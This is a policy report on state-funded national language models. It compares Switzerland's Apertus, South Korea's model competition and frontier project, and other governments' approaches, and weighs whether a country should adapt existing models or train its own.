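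Independent scores are scarce. Artificial Analysis gives no Intelligence Index score for Apertus 70B Instruct 1.0 and says the model has no public interface for testing. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists an Intelligence Index of 7.7 for the same version and ranks it 223rd. It does not say which edition of the index it used, so the score is hard to compare with those of newer models.

The digital agency Liip (2026) has tested Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 in ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the city of Zurich's official web pages. On the same 20 questions, with answers marked from 1 to 6, Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70, up from 4.40 for version 1.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, averaged 5.15. In everyday use, 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers were good, compared with 40% for version 1.0 and 87% for Luna. Apertus 1.5 was also more likely to refuse when it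 could not find the answer. For example, it declined to name the mayor, whereas version 1.0 had named the previous one.

The comparison is not quite fair to Apertus. The Apertus chatbot used a different search model, which sometimes ranked outdated documents first, and Liip gave it only half as much source text because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's. But Luna won as a whole system at a given price, which is the comparison a city has to make when choosing a chatbot.

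### The first year of use

By its first anniversary, Apertus had passed four million downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A download does not mean anyone uses the model. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo of at least 70 outside deployments. He also knew of more than 100 adapted versions, including one from Singapore.

The best-documented uses involve sensitive documents or Swiss languages. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on local hardware to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and find politicians who have contradicted themselves. In such cases, a better model may not be an acceptable substitute if it runs on a foreign company's servers.

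Some early users called Apertus unusable. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with the model, prefers it for many translation jobs but finds that even version 1.5 trails other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Liip did not consider Apertus ready and had not used it for any client by the time of Swissinfo's article.

Federico Magnolfi, head of language processing at Artificialy, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it is plausible. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a 74-fold difference in compute corresponds to a delay of ln 74 / ln 10, or 1.9 years. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's full range for that rate gives delays of about one to six years.

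Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says in the CSCS announcement that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The difference in compute is large enough to explain the two-year delay, so it would be wrong to treat the delay as a failure of public ownership. A private laboratory with the same budget would probably also have been far behind. For the same reason, Apertus cannot show that a public laboratory with a frontier budget would succeed.

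Apertus shows that public institutions can complete a training run of nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and document every stage. It also weakens the claim that nobody can build a useful model while respecting opt-outs, because its 8B model matched Llama's at similar compute before post-training.

### The cost of serving Apertus

Public AI, the official international deployer of Apertus, offers the model to the public through its Inference Utility, which has a chat website and a developer platform. The service offers the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 without a login, as well as the 70B reasoning model (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). CSCS runs a separate service for its own users and, through them, Swiss academia.

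Commercial prices give a rough idea of what a larger public service would cost. The Swiss hosting company Infomaniak charges $0.87 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens for the 70B version of Apertus 1.5, according to modelcompare.dev's *Apertus v1.5 70B*. If each person sent 5,000 tokens a day, including documents, and received 1,000, the service would cost about $2.70 per person a year, or $24 million for Switzerland's roughly nine million people. That annual cost is more than the one-time $9 million to $18 million for the 6 million GPU-hours of the original training run. If the reasoning mode added 5,000 output tokens per person a day, the annual total would rise to about $75 million.

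The price is high partly because Apertus 70B uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. The Swiss team looked into a mixture-of-experts design for version 1.0 but had not tested it enough to risk using it. A small customer base probably adds to the price, because the host has to keep expensive chips ready whether or not anyone is using them.

Artificial Analysis lists an Apertus 8B model on Public AI's service at $0.11 per million tokens, which would cut the national bill without the reasoning mode to about $2 million a year. A public operator's costs could be higher or lower than these prices, but a government that wanted to offer every resident a free assistant could afford the 8B model much more easily than the 70B. It would have to decide whether the smaller model's answers were good enough.

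## State-funded national models, 2025 to 2026

The institutions that built Apertus did not aim for the frontier. South Korea aimed for near-frontier models but left private companies to build and own them. Its programme is therefore more a test of state funding than of public ownership.

### South Korea's competition

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the programme in June 2025. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the ministry wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the leading frontier models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The state supplied chips and data, and planned to drop teams in stages until two remained.

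The ministry made its first cut in January 2026. LG's team led with 90.2 points out of 100, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for lack of originality because it had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form a model can process, without retraining them from newly initialised weights. The licences allowed this, but the ministry wanted proof that each team could build its whole model from scratch. It also cut NC AI in the same round. The original plan was to drop only one of the five teams, so NC AI probably lost on points. The ministry then ran an extra selection to fill the empty place, and Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, joined in February.

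The state's help is modest by frontier standards. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half. Six months' rental costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. A B200 can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual pretraining precision. At 25% of that speed, 1,000 of them would do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. That is somewhat more than the training compute for Apertus 70B and less than a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A team that wanted a larger run would have to add its own chips.

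### The August 2026 evaluation

The ministry eliminated Motif, one of four teams in the second evaluation, although Motif 3 had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

| Team | Model size (parameters) | Index score | Share of Motif's score |
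|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 314 billion | 47 | 100% |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 79% |
| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 74% |
| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | 66% |

The last column gives upper limits on each team's share of the top score, because the world's best model scored higher than Motif 3. None of the three teams that advanced could have been close to the 95% target, and the best of them, Upstage, had at most 79%. Motif would have met the target only if the world's best model had scored 49.5 or less. An easier set of tests would give the same models higher percentages, but the ministry itself chose this index.

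Size did not help much either. LG's model has more than twice as many parameters as Motif's and scored 16 points lower.

The ministry awarded 40 of the 100 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user ratings. It published averages but no team's total. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's detailed results, and subtracting them from the published averages gives the average for the other three teams:

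| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.9 |

Motif led by 2.8 points on benchmarks but lost 2.3 points in the expert evaluation and 4.7 in the user evaluation.

The scoring formula also shrank Motif's lead. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the ministry divided each score by four, so a 16-point lead over LG became a four-point lead. Even a model that matched the world's best would have received fewer than 25 points, unless the best had scored 100. If the ministry had instead given Motif the full 25 points and scaled the other teams' scores in proportion, Motif would have gained about 3.6 points relative to its rivals' average and trailed that average by only about half a point. It might have overtaken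 at least one of them.

Motif objected to the result and asked for the detailed scores. It also asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, since a familiar brand could have swayed them. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance and that the project values practical use as well as performance, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Users' points came from specialists and 185 members of the public. The ministry says the public's ratings did not change who advanced, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis about suspicions that developers had tuned models to the benchmarks, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

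The ministry's praise for the winners helps to explain the outcome. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments. Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and was working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Motif had joined the programme only six months earlier and could hardly match that. The weighting is reasonable if the aim is to get Korean companies and agencies to use Korean AI. But it fits badly with a target of 95% of frontier performance, because the index comparing Korean models with the world's best accounted for only a quarter of the points, so a team could do better by finding customers than by closing the gap with the frontier.

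### The frontier project

By October 2026 the ministry had decided that the competition could not reach the frontier. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said global competition had entered a new phase after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The companies told him that 1,000 chips each would not be enough and that the country had to pool its resources. The ministry therefore announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the state's investment with private money.

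Most of the state's money is for hardware. The September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for talent, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about $285,000 per chip, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. The data budget should buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality text and other material, at roughly $600 per million. Apertus was trained on 15 times as many tokens, but most of them came from the open web.

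Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks Korea can come close to the best Chinese models if it combines state and private money, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. That target is hard but not absurd given the money involved. Each year, Anthropic spends more than 11 times the state's contribution on computing. At that ratio, the catch-up formula gives a delay of about a year if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, and three and a half years if it falls twofold. An opposition lawmaker put the expected private investment at 11 trillion won, which would bring the total to about 16 trillion won ($12 billion). If the project spent all of that in one year, the delay would shrink to about six months in the faster case and under two years in the slower one. Epoch AI estimated that the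 best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier. Korea therefore probably needs the private money, and needs to spend it quickly, to reach its goal.

These delays are optimistic because the formula assumes that spending at the frontier stays constant and ignores the time needed to deliver and install chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly three years on 10,000 chips as fast as the B200. Vera Rubin chips are faster, so the actual time would be shorter, but by then Grok 4 will no longer represent what the leading developers are doing.

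South Korea's National Assembly passed a national budget of 825 trillion won for 2027 on 2 December 2026 (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The science ministry's share includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, of which 4.6 trillion will pay for the chips, data and talent for a world-class Korean model (박, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, 2026). The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion, which is probably why some reports give 4.6 and others 4.7. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose in February 2027 where to invest (이, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, 2026).

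### The critics and the ministry's answer

The old competition continues alongside the new frontier project. The ministry expects to choose the competition's two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and agencies to switch to the frontier model as soon as one exists, leaving the other models with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the old competition was also meant to reach the frontier of its day. He wants the government to say what the new model should achieve and by when, and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

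Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon answers that industry does not always need the largest model. He says cost, speed, security and specialisation can matter more, though a frontier model would help with cybersecurity and unsolved scientific problems. This is a good reason to have small models as well as a large one, but a weaker reason to keep an elimination contest between general-purpose models, since a developer of a frontier model can usually make smaller versions of it. His argument is strongest if the two finalists specialise, as the ministry now intends.

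Other critics worry about favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, warned that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a monopoly for a favoured group. He also asked whether the government would pressure firms to invest, and complained that the ministry had not produced even the document that first proposed the project. Bae replied that the ministry had handed over all official records, though some meetings had no minutes. He said the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the competition's two finalists. It switched to an open call and equity because giving a chosen company 10,000 chips or more would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

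An open call makes the choice fairer, but the winner will still receive most of the money. The ministry says the returns on the equity should go back to the public, which a grant would not ensure. It has not decided whether to create a joint company or invest in some other way, nor whether to admit foreign investors. It is not yet clear how much control the state will have. The conflict-of-interest objection that Nathan Sanders and Schneier raised to the American share plan applies here too.

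Korean experts also want the state to create demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI and build as few public chatbots as possible itself, to avoid crowding out private firms. Advocates of a public option want almost the opposite, because they hope a public service will put pressure on companies. South Korea has followed Ko's approach. Its "AI for All" programme has 250 billion won for 2027 to offer chatbots and agents that use Korean models to the public, through groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. The ministry says this can serve ten million people a day, which comes to less than $20 a year for each daily user. The companies still decide how to train the models.

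### Four ways for a state to provide AI

Sitaraman and Parek, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, compared nine governments and found four models of public provision: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Their paper, *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), does not cover South Korea, and it classifies governments rather than individual projects. But the plain meaning of the labels also gives a rough way to sort projects:

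| Project | Who builds the model | Starting point | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, competition | Private companies | From scratch | Outsourced provision |
| South Korea, frontier project | Companies with state equity | Undecided | State-corporate fusion |
| India, Sarvam's models | A private company | From scratch | Outsourced provision |
| European Union, OpenEuroLLM | Universities, companies and computing centres | From scratch | Networked collaboration |
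| United Arab Emirates, K2 Think V2 | A state-backed university | The university's own base model | Public option |
| Singapore, SEA-LION | A national research programme | Existing open-weight models | Public option |

India's programme resembles South Korea's. The government subsidises computing for selected companies, and one of them, Sarvam AI, presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. The European Union spreads its money more widely. OpenEuroLLM has about twenty partners and a budget of about €37 million, not counting time on public supercomputers. That is about a hundredth of what South Korea plans to invest in one frontier project, and too little to bring OpenEuroLLM near the frontier even if its partners coordinated perfectly.

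K2 Think V2 is the model in this group most similar to Apertus. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the 70-billion-parameter model in January 2026. Only months earlier, the university had built the first K2 Think on a model from Alibaba. For version 2, it used a base model that it had trained itself and published with its data and code.

SEA-LION's developers trained their first models, released in late 2023, from scratch. For later versions, they have taken open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages. The current SEA-LION could not have entered the Korean competition under the rule that eliminated Naver Cloud. But this approach lets Singapore start with the knowledge and skills of a model that a much richer developer has already paid for, and pay only for the improvement it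 needs.

### Adapt or train from scratch

The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends something close to Singapore's approach for most countries. It argues that governments should decide layer by layer what to build at home and where to rely on trusted partners, because few countries can afford every layer from chips to applications. It says that countries that choose this way do best but names none, so the strategy is plausible but not backed by much evidence.

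South Korea's ministry wants to invest $3.5 billion, plus private money, to come close to Chinese models whose weights are already free to download. That would be a poor purchase if measured by capability alone, but South Korea would gain control over the model's data and design, and a team that can train such a model again. A country that wants better public services next year can get more from adapting an existing model and testing it well.

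The main objection is that the supply of free models could end. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, so the loss would be gradual. If a country uses an open-weight model four months behind the frontier and its developer stops publishing, the country will be 16 months behind a year later, unless another developer fills the gap or it can train a successor. Further training on local data can improve the old model for particular tasks, but is unlikely to match a new generation of models. Trust is also a problem, because open weights do not reveal what data a developer used or whether it built in unwanted behaviour. Fully open models such as K2 Think V2 and Apertus reduce that risk, but they perform somewhat worse.

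The same objection is much weaker for chips, because training its own model does not free a country from foreign hardware. Over four-fifths of the South Korean state's frontier budget goes to computing built around an American company's chips. Training from scratch also makes a country more exposed to an export ban, which would leave existing machines running but stop the next large training run. A country that only adapts and serves models could continue for longer with the chips it has. Upstage's work with FuriosaAI is a small step toward Korean hardware, though running a finished model on domestic chips is much easier than training one on them.

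For most states, adapting existing models is therefore the better way to get useful AI, and the reason to train their own is to keep the skills to do so. Keeping those skills does not require a near-frontier model. A training run the size of Apertus's gives engineers practice with thousands of chips, and a state can repeat it every year or two for a small fraction of South Korea's frontier budget. If foreign models became unavailable, these skills would not make up for a shortage of chips, but a country with such a team could start on a larger model without first having to learn how.
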